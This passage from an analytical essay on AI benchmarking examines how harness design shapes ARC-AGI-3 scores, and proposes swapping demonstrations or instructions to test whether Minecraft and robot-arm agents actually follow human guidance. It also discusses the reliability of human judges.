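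ARC Prize had previously put more weight on how the models reasoned. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recorded attempts by two earlier models. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the failures found in that review. The models noticed what an action did without working out the general rule, mistook a game for one they already knew, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use later. Poor reasoning could explain some of these failures, but a model that loses its earlier thinking every turn might behave in much the same way.

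OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is strong. Neither setting contains information about the games, and any developer who uses OpenAI's models can use both. The people who set the human baseline also remembered their thinking from one move to the next. But the prompt specified that the model's visible reply would carry over, so the model could have written down whatever it needed.

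Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still not allowed, but that general settings any customer could use were acceptable. He conceded that using different settings for different companies' models created "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

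The same article says OpenAI's score of 38.3 percent beat the 30.2 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That comparison is doubtful because the Claude score apparently came from the private games and the OpenAI score from the public ones.

### Two harnesses on one leaderboard

The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features each company built for its own models, such as preserved reasoning and compaction.

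ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the following scores for a newer OpenAI model on private games. Reasoning effort sets how much private thinking the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

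The adapter raised the score at every level of effort and made the runs cheaper. At maximum effort, the cost fell from about $26,000 to $17,000. These results on private games confirm what OpenAI had reported for an earlier model on public ones.

Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this. It is possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort does some of its thinking in private reasoning, which the harness discards. The scores come from single runs, though, so chance may also have played a part.

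In December 2026, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported these newer scores:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points under the Standard harness, but by 2.5 with adapters. Claude comes first under the Standard harness but has no adapter score, so these figures don't show whether adapters would change the order of the top models.

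A harness that treats every model identically can still favour some of them. If one company trains its model to rely on private reasoning and another trains its model to write good visible notes, a harness that keeps only the notes puts the first model at a disadvantage. The Standard score depends on both how well a model learns a game and how well it takes notes in a particular format. The adapter score measures the model combined with its maker's memory software, a combination closer to what customers use.

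Neither kind of score reflects much hand-engineering in the sense that applied to BASALT, because neither harness includes advice on how to play. But the adapter scores are now so close to 100 percent that they barely distinguish the leading models.

Comparing public and private scores doesn't settle much either. ARC Prize watches the gap between them for signs that models have become too familiar with the games, according to its testing policy (*ARC Prize Verified*). But the policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, while the launch paper described them as easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games. If those games are harder, the model may have had some previous exposure to them, but a gap that small could be chance.

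### How much do elaborate harnesses add?

Purpose-built harnesses have produced some very large gains on the public games. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 13.3 percent in the foundation's own test. The harness provided a memory system and instructions to write a program that predicts each action's effect, correct it after every wrong prediction, and use it to search for a plan. OpenAI's two general settings had raised the same model's score on the same games by 25 points, so perhaps a third of the 72-point gain was available without these instructions.

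Some of the top scores also benefited from second attempts. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes a program for each game's rules and uses it to plan. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game. When it scored below 80 on a game, they ran the stronger Claude Fable 5 and kept the higher score. This is a reasonable way to build a working system, but the 99 percent score is hard to compare with a single run of one model because it combines results from two models and keeps the better score on retried games.

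Even one sentence in a prompt can carry knowledge of the benchmark. *VISTA* (2026) uses the same prompt for every ARC-AGI-3 game, and it instructs the model to finish in as few actions as possible. In the official test, the foundation doesn't tell models how it will score them. The score falls with the square of the number of actions, so a model given this information can benefit from thinking longer before each move. The instruction isn't specific to any game, but only someone who knew the scoring rule would be likely to include it.

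Simple harnesses have scored close to elaborate ones. Fox and colleagues, whose team had made the Duke harness, also took the searchable log they had used in NetHack and tested it on ARC-AGI-3, with a prompt of about 30 lines. With GPT-5.5, this system averaged 41.2 percent on the public games, compared with 45.1 percent for an earlier harness by Rodionov with a prompt of about 600 lines. The simpler system used less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for). With Claude Opus 4.6, it scored 42.4 percent, about three points more than a harness that divided the work among an orchestrator and four specialised subagents.

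Adding the log raised the scores of ordinary coding agents by 18 points on average. The log is a general form of memory that would work in any game whose moves can be recorded. Adding tools for taking notes and keeping files improved scores little further.

Rodionov tested four versions of a more elaborate design to find out which instructions helped. All four could write and run code. The simplest version had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The second also had to maintain a program that simulated the game, the third had to simplify that program regularly, and the fourth had to check it against everything that had happened so far. Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort.

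The fourth version always came first, though sometimes by a small margin, and it used far more resources. Requiring a program did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, agents that only had to write a description did better than those that also had to maintain a simulator. Using a better model or raising the reasoning effort often made more difference than changing versions.

With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the simplest version completed every public level in 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The version with checking was still more efficient, but the model no longer needed checking to finish the levels. One would expect this result from Sutton's essay, but GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, and its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov did not test the agents on private games.

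In NetHack, hand-written skills still helped models a great deal after further training. The difference may come from what the developers supplied. Rodionov's instructions describe how to investigate a game, which a strong model can apparently do by itself. The NetHack skills carry out long sequences of moves, and a model would need to write and test a lot of code to replace them.

### Pokémon

Pokémon runs are hard to compare for the same reason. OpenAI cites GPT-5.6 Sol's completion of *Pokémon FireRed* as one reason to be surprised by the model's low ARC-AGI-3 score, and says the model used a "vision-only harness". Another harness might read the player's position and the surrounding map from the game's memory and give them to the model as text, or provide a command for walking to any spot. If one model finished the game with such help and another got stuck without it, the result would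 not show which model plays better.

FireRed is also a weak comparison for ARC-AGI-3. It is a famous game, so a language model's training data will contain a great deal about it, including walkthroughs. To finish it, a model has to keep track of a plan for many hours, but it doesn't have to discover the rules of an unknown game.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) describes a system that builds its own tools for playing Pokémon. In earlier tests on *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald*, it started with no stored memories, hand-made tools or game-specific advice, and reached the early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-crafted harness did. This makes it a useful control for comparing models, because a difference in results cannot come from Pokémon knowledge that one developer added and another left out. The harnesses will still differ, since a stronger model will also write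 itself a better one.

### Harnesses that models write for themselves

Continual Harness gives the model four things it can edit while playing: its prompt, a memory of facts and possible rules, a library of skills written in Python, and subagents for particular jobs. The Refiner, a separate model call, reads the record of play at regular intervals and after every completed level or lost game, then corrects all four. The model's weights stay the same.

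Karten's team tested Continual Harness on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 20.54 percent, completed 64 levels and cost $774. The same model in Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25 percent and cost $5,674, although it completed 70 levels.

Continual Harness could win despite completing fewer levels than Hermes because the scoring formula rewards using fewer actions. On the levels it completed, Continual Harness took an average of 1.48 times as many actions as the human baseline, while Hermes took 15.3 times as many. A level finished at 1.48 times the baseline earns about 46 percent, and one finished at 15.3 times earns about 0.4 percent. Hermes's much higher action limit probably also widened the gaps in levels completed and actions taken.

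Continual Harness used saved skills to choose 62 percent of its actions. Hermes also wrote useful programs, such as ones that found paths or read the grid, but it hardly ever saved them and had to write them again. Karten attributes Continual Harness's better score largely to its reuse of saved skills. This is plausible but not proven, because the two systems differed in other ways and each played every game only once.

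An agent that stores what it has learned as code can automatically check it against past events. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) first had its agent keep notes in ordinary prose. These grew to 2,416 entries, which the agent had to condense to 106. The agent couldn't check them automatically because a computer can't run a rule written in prose. The paper then switched to scripts. If a script predicts that a click will open a door and the record shows that the door stayed shut, the agent knows that the rule is wrong.

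Some competitors found that a model did better with fewer hand-crafted tools. ARC Prize (2026), which announces the first milestone prize in the Kaggle competition, describes the three leading open-source entries as of June. The winner, from Tufa Labs, let a small language model write and run Python as it played. The team reported that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed entrant built a framework that could generate several possible moves and choose among them, but its best run had these features switched off.

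The second-placed entry did include hand-written rules. When it needed to explore, it prioritised clicking on small shapes in rare colours that looked like buttons, and it stopped clicking on types of object that never reacted. These rules rely on a developer's knowledge of what puzzle games tend to look like. The team could switch off each rule to measure its effect, but the announcement doesn't include those measurements. The other two teams' reports are not controlled experiments either.

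Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the leaderboard that competitors could see during the contest. It had nine hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. Its agents tested hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. Frieder credits the score to a combination of design and training choices, not to any one of them.

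### Engineering or learning?

A harness that a model writes for itself can end up looking just like one hand-engineered by a programmer who knew the game. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code in the harness by Fox and colleagues, the model produced a small software library for some games. For a maze with guards, it began with a program called `maze_solver.py`, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols.

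Hand-engineering differs from learning in how much of the finished behaviour a reader could have predicted from the code before the agent started playing. With Astra, a reader could have predicted that the model would write and test programs, but not that it would need one for patrols. The model learned what to put in those programs from the game, even though its weights never changed.

People still engineered the way the agent learned. In Continual Harness, they decided when the Refiner would run and gave each memory a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule confirmed repeatedly). Similarly, in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), people wrote a control program that starts the game and sends fixed prompts, as well as files of empty interfaces that the agent had to fill in. Like the hand-written operations of 2020, this is engineering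 for a type of problem, but it leaves much more for the agent to find out.

The answer also depends on when the agent wrote its files. Neither Fox and colleagues nor Rodionov let their agents carry anything over from one ARC-AGI-3 game to the next, so whatever an agent wrote about a game's rules came from that game or from what the model already knew. The a-evolve entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* instead used nine skills it had extracted from competition logs. If an agent brings such skills to games like the ones they came from, the skills give it the same advantage as a developer's script would, regardless of who wrote them.

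Training can hide this kind of preparation. On each track of the contest, one of the entries Frieder selected used weights adjusted by reinforcement learning. On ARC-AGI-3, the system switched to those weights after six hours. None of that training used the test games, but the weights may reflect experience with similar games, which nobody can read there as they could in a prompt or a script.

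## How can a tester tell whether an agent followed human guidance?

A reviewer can find a script by reading an agent's code, but nobody can read a trained network's weights in the same way. A tester can instead change what people ask the agent for and check whether its behaviour changes to match. If somebody had replaced the house-building demonstrations in BASALT with recordings of people building watchtowers, GoUp's agent would still have built houses, because its programmers had written the building code by hand.

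### From a score to a claim

A score supports a claim about an ability only if several assumptions hold. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides the inference into four parts: the phenomenon researchers care about, a task that represents it, a metric for scoring the task, and the claim they make from the score. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

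BASALT uses four Minecraft tasks to test whether an agent can learn from people what they want, and judges assess how well it does them. A hand-engineered agent can do the tasks well without learning from people, so the judges' verdicts still measure its performance on the tasks but no longer show whether it learned what people want from them.

Bayes' rule shows how much damage this does. When a tester sees an agent succeed, the odds that it learned the task (as opposed to following a script) change as follows:

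new odds = old odds × P(success | learned) / P(success | scripted)

If a good learning agent would complete 60 percent of houses and a script would complete 90 percent, a completed house multiplies the odds that the agent learned by two-thirds, which is weak evidence that it did not. On a goal that the script's author never expected, the learner might succeed half the time and the script one time in fifty, so a success would multiply those odds by 25.

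The same weakness affects much broader claims. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticise treating a few influential benchmarks as milestones towards flexible, general AI. They argue that presenting such benchmarks as measures of general ability is a problem of construct validity. BASALT's organisers claimed less, but even a modest claim about learning from people needs evidence that the tasks required such learning.

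Benchmark designers often offer no evidence that a benchmark measures what they say it does. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4 percent of those 445 offered such evidence. About 78 percent defined the ability being tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The review covered only language models and excluded contests like BASALT.

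One of its eight recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon. For instance, if a test also requires background knowledge, designers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings for evidence that the benchmarks were valid. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank the models in a similar order, and benchmarks for different abilities should agree less. But for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks for different abilities often agreed as strongly as benchmarks for the same ability. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

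This method would do little to expose hand-engineering in BASALT. GoUp might well win a second Minecraft building contest because its programmers could write scripts for that too, and the two rankings would then agree for the wrong reason. Similarly, Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks that tested the same ability.

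### Changing the guidance and nothing else

A more direct test is to change only the guidance (an instruction, a set of demonstrations or people's comparisons) and keep the world, the tools and the agent's design the same.

| Change | An agent that uses the guidance | An agent that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Does worse, unless it can infer the task in some other way | Behaves as before |
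| Scramble it | Has no clear right answer | Behaves as before |
| Swap it for a different goal | Pursues the new goal | Pursues the old goal |

Swapping the guidance gives the clearest result. An agent that does well without guidance may be running a script, but it may also have worked out the task from its surroundings, just as a person who walks into a kitchen full of dirty plates might wash them without being asked. Results from scrambled guidance are even harder to interpret, because when the instruction is gibberish, carrying on with the usual task may be a sensible guess.

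The tester should record what the agent did as well as whether it succeeded. For two goals A and B that an agent can't achieve in the same attempt, let p(A | B) be the share of attempts in which it achieves A after receiving guidance towards B. A simple measure of how far the guidance steers the agent is

½ [p(A | A) − p(A | B) + p(B | B) − p(B | A)]

An agent that always achieves the goal it was shown scores 1. An agent that behaves the same way under both kinds of guidance scores 0, even if it is very good at achieving A. An agent that tries to follow the guidance and fails also scores near 0. Its four success rates will all be low, however, while a script will have a high success rate on the goal it was written for.

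The work needed to swap the guidance depends on when the agent receives it. If the agent reads an instruction before each attempt, the tester only has to change a sentence. An agent that learns from demonstrations usually does so during training, so the tester has to retrain it. BASALT's organisers already retrained the leading entries, for up to four days each, and swapping the guidance on every task would have roughly doubled that work.

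### A waterfall from two viewpoints

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent learned from people how to photograph a waterfall. The tester prepares two sets of demonstrations. In set A, players go down to the foot of the mountain and photograph the whole drop. In set B, they stay on the ledge and photograph the water falling below them. The written task is the same for both sets, since either photograph could be a "scenic picture".

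A tester may be able to use existing recordings. The published BASALT data include 4,176 waterfall episodes, and in 98 percent of them the player chose when to end the episode, which is also when the photograph is taken. A tester could sort the final frames into two sets by viewpoint. The sets should be equally large and show similar terrain, because otherwise a change in the agent's behaviour might come from the terrain rather than the preferred view.

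The tester then trains each agent once on each set and gives it 20 attempts in the same worlds. The results might look like this:

| Agent | Demonstrations | Photo from below | Photo from the ledge | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | A | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Learner | B | 3 | 14 | 3 |
| Script | A | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Script | B | 19 | 0 | 1 |

On the measure above, the learner scores ½ (0.80 − 0.15 + 0.70 − 0.10), or about 0.63, with a standard error of at most about 0.12. The script scores 0, but it would probably have won an ordinary contest that favoured views from below, with 19 good pictures to the learner's 16.

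A partly scripted agent may follow some kinds of guidance but not others. KAIROS's 2021 agent learned from demonstrations how to move around, so recordings of a different route up the mountain might have changed its route. But where it stood for the photograph was scripted, and no demonstration could have changed that. A tester therefore has to vary the guidance for the specific behaviour the claim is about. KAIROS's own comparison of versions replaced learned navigation with random movement, which changed the agent but kept the guidance the same.

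### Tests with part of the input missing

Language researchers have long withheld part of a model's input to check whether a benchmark requires it. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. Models trained on the second sentence alone did much better than guessing, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues in them. For example, they used "not" more often in sentences that contradicted the first.

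Others have run similar tests on agents that follow written directions through buildings. When they withheld either the directions or the pictures, some of the agents still beat simple baselines. These results show that an agent given both could earn some of its score using only one, though they don't prove that it ignores the other.

### Robots that ignored their instructions

Robotics is a closer parallel to BASALT. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers train these models on demonstrations and often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. Scores are close to the maximum. For example, *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average success rate of 97.6 percent.

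Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, explain why such scores may mean little. LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, visual settings, objects and tests of success as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting arrangement differs, and by so little that people can hardly see it. A model that recognises the scene can often repeat the movements it learned there without using the instruction.

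Zhou and colleagues replaced the salad dressing instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", and the model still reached for the salad dressing with nearly the same movements. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on nothing where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the model picked up the soup. They give these results as illustrations and do not count how often each happened.

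LIBERO-PRO measures such failures systematically by changing the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. It tested three models, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, with 50 attempts at each task. Models that succeeded over 90 percent of the time on ordinary LIBERO fell to zero in some settings, mainly when the objects' positions or the task changed. In one set of tasks with moved objects, π₀.₅ succeeded 38 percent of the time, while the other two never did.

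The paper is less consistent about reworded instructions. Its introduction describes severe sensitivity to small changes in wording, but its results section describes apparent stability and attributes it to overfitting.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, examined the wording more closely. They tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including moved cameras, different lighting and rewritten instructions. One rewrite turned "push the plate to the front of the stove" into a request to propel the flat surface used for holding food towards the area for adjusting cooking heat. These are some of the success rates:

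| Model | Original | Instruction reworded | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 71.8% | 4.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 61.0% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 26.8% | 1.1% |

Across the ten models, rewording reduced success by 25 points on average, less than any other change except new backgrounds. This could mean that the models understood language well, or that they hardly used it. Rewording can't distinguish these explanations because the goal stays the same, so both kinds of model should still attempt the original task.

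Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO's object tasks and got much worse only on its long tasks, which have more steps. Then, in a scene where the models had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they asked for the tomato sauce, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero. Recordings showed that the arms usually went for the original object, and one model that was supposed to fetch butter picked up the soup. Without the recordings, the failures could have meant that the models had reached for the new object and missed.

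Fei and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. A model that did so would have scored the same when the words changed, but OpenVLA's score fell by 50 points. The words evidently affected how well the models performed, even though they rarely determined which object the models went for.

The models did use their cameras. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the images, success fell almost to zero. KAIROS's building script replayed a recorded sequence of key presses, so once started, it would have continued without any images.

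### Reworded instructions and new goals in 2026

Some later high scores on these tests don't settle whether the models follow instructions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded on 96.75 percent of attempts on LIBERO and 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus, with 83.86 percent on the LIBERO-Plus variants that reword the instructions. But those variants keep the intended task the same, as *DIVA* (2026) explains, so a model can pass them without taking its goal from the words. OpenVLA-OFT, which did especially badly on the goal swap, had scored 79.5 percent on the same set of variants. *RoboSeed* also cautions that its comparison doesn't demonstrate understanding of all language variations.

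An average score can also hide the fact that a model ignores its instructions. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a scoring procedure for LIBERO-PRO that gives a model 200 attempts under each of four kinds of change and averages the four success rates. A model that ignored its instructions could score 95 percent with altered objects and with reworded instructions, but zero with moved objects and with new tasks. Its average of 47.5 percent would look like partial success on all four. Only the separate score on new tasks would show that it failed whenever it was asked to do something new.

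Making a model more robust to visual changes doesn't necessarily help it with language. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) reports a method that made a model perform much more reliably when the scene looked different, but the model still scored low on reworded instructions.

### Why the swap catches scripts and learned habits

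A programmer wrote GoUp's building routine, but the robot arms' models learned to reach for the alphabet soup in training, probably because the scene alone was often enough to identify the task.

The swap detects both the single-task script and the trained network that relies on the scene, because it tests only how behaviour depends on guidance. An agent that follows instructions chooses its actions from a distribution π(a | o, l), which depends on its observation o and the instruction l. The script and the network both act from π(a | o), so changing l does not change their behaviour.

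The test doesn't show whether a programmer wrote a shortcut that ignores the guidance or a network learned one. A programmer can rewrite a script, but a network needs training in which the same scene comes with different goals, so that it can't predict the right action from the picture alone.

More data of other kinds may not be enough. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 extra demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds and wording. Success with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but success with reworded instructions rose only from 81.0 to 85.8 percent. They made the new demonstrations by replaying LIBERO's existing movements in altered scenes, so the model got more varied views and descriptions of the old goals but no practice at pursuing new ones.

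### How reliable are human judges?

A program can check whether the tomato sauce is in the basket, but in BASALT people must judge whether a picture is scenic. A test of whether an agent followed guidance can then be no more reliable than those judgements.

Judges in 2021 often couldn't choose between two agents. Milani and colleagues report that 80 percent of that year's comparisons ended in a draw. In 2022, the rate was much lower:

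| Task | Comparisons | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| Cave | 722 | 28% |
| Waterfall | 682 | 31% |
| House | 731 | 44% |
| Pen | 914 | 44% |

Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the drop in draws between the contests may be due to the change of judges. The organisers had replaced a small pool of contractors with crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. They also asked for written reasons and threw out 417 poor answers, about 12 percent of the total. The agents had improved as well, which may have made the differences between them easier to see.

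Fewer draws don't necessarily mean better judging, since a careless judge who always clicks "left" never records a draw. A better check is to show the same pair of videos to two judges and see how often they agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If 80 percent of verdicts are draws and the rest split evenly between left and right, two judges who answer at random at those rates will agree 66 percent of the time. With 37 percent draws, the overall rate for 2022, they will agree about 34 percent of the time. An observed agreement of 80 percent would therefore give a κ of 0.41 under the 2021 pattern and 0.70 under the 2022 pattern.

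A draw can also record either two equally good attempts or two complete failures, and TrueSkill treats them alike. In the waterfall task, for example, judges were instructed to choose "draw" on the question about location if neither player had made a waterfall.

Shah and colleagues point out that BASALT's scores are only relative. One entrant would therefore still come first even if all the entrants ignored the demonstrations.

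The expert players and the random agent on the 2022 leaderboard are fixed reference points. GoUp's average score is 57 percent of the way from random play to the experts, and UniTeam's is 41 percent. These figures are easier to interpret than a rank, although equal steps on the TrueSkill scale may not be equal steps in quality. They measure how well an agent did the task but don't show where it learned to do it.

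### What BEDD added

BEDD, the dataset that turned BASALT into a standing benchmark in 2023, gives later researchers the same reference points. It contains recordings and judges' verdicts for 17 competitors: 13 teams, the cloning baseline, the random agent and the two experts. A researcher can have judges compare a new agent with the old recordings instead of running a new contest. Milani and colleagues spent $14,849 on judging in 2022, nearly $5 per usable comparison, so reusing the old verdicts saves a lot of money.

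The 3,049 comparisons contain 27,905 separate judgements, counting answers to specific questions as well as the overall choice. In the cave task, GoUp's agent was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves but struggled to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect its cave detector was the weak point.

Some of the questions are about one player at a time, such as whether a pen held at least two animals of the same kind. The answers don't depend on how other players did, so a tester can compare them across contests with different entrants. In a swap test, judges could likewise say whether each photograph was taken from below or from the ledge, without knowing which demonstrations the agent had received.

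The random agent provides a check on the judges because it should do badly on every question except the one about harming the village, where an agent that achieves nothing may do well. The written reasons were less informative than the ratings. An automatic analysis of their tone found no significant difference between comparisons that included the random agent and those that included UniTeam, even though UniTeam's rating was far higher.

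Some of BEDD's demonstrations fail the written task, so an agent that copied them would be following its guidance and still fail. In 67 of the cave recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of ending the episode. In a few waterfall recordings, the player stared at the finished waterfall until time ran out. Such recordings make up less than 1 percent of the total.

The benchmark's rules forbid changes to the game but allow developers to simplify the agent's actions if they do so for every method they compare. The rules don't directly address hand-engineering, rule out scripts, or require a second set of demonstrations. The paper lists the seeds for all the test worlds, so a developer could visit each village before writing any code. Milani and colleagues warn that researchers may overfit to these few tasks and create a false impression of progress.

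### Scripts with adjustable settings

A developer who expects a swap test can prepare for it. Suppose the waterfall script has a setting for where to stand, and other code sets it to "below" or "ledge" based on the final frames of the demonstrations. If the building code is reliable, this agent could score close to 1 on the measure of guidance, higher than the learner in the example.

The agent would follow human guidance, but only on the one choice its developer had left open. Three two-way settings, for height, distance and side, would give it eight possible views. If the demonstrators had cared about getting the village into the background, the script could not have responded. The same limitation could be harder to notice in an agent that uses a language model to interpret what people want and pick the closest match from a library of ready-made routines.

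A successful swap is therefore evidence only about the kind of variation tested. Testers can make preparation harder by choosing the variation after developers submit their code, as contests with hidden tasks do. They can also change several preferences at once, which quickly multiplies the combinations a developer would have to foresee.

Removing the guidance can also make a good agent look suspicious. A language model may have prior knowledge that people like to see the whole waterfall, and may take a good picture without any demonstrations. Asking for an unusual view would show whether the model follows guidance that conflicts with that knowledge.

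A learner that passes the swap may still have understood very little. One agent may have learned that people like looking out over the valley, while another may only copy where they stood. Both will move to the ledge after training on set B. To tell them apart, the tester needs a mountain where the ledge faces a wall of rock and the valley is visible only from somewhere else, because the agent that copies positions will photograph the rock.
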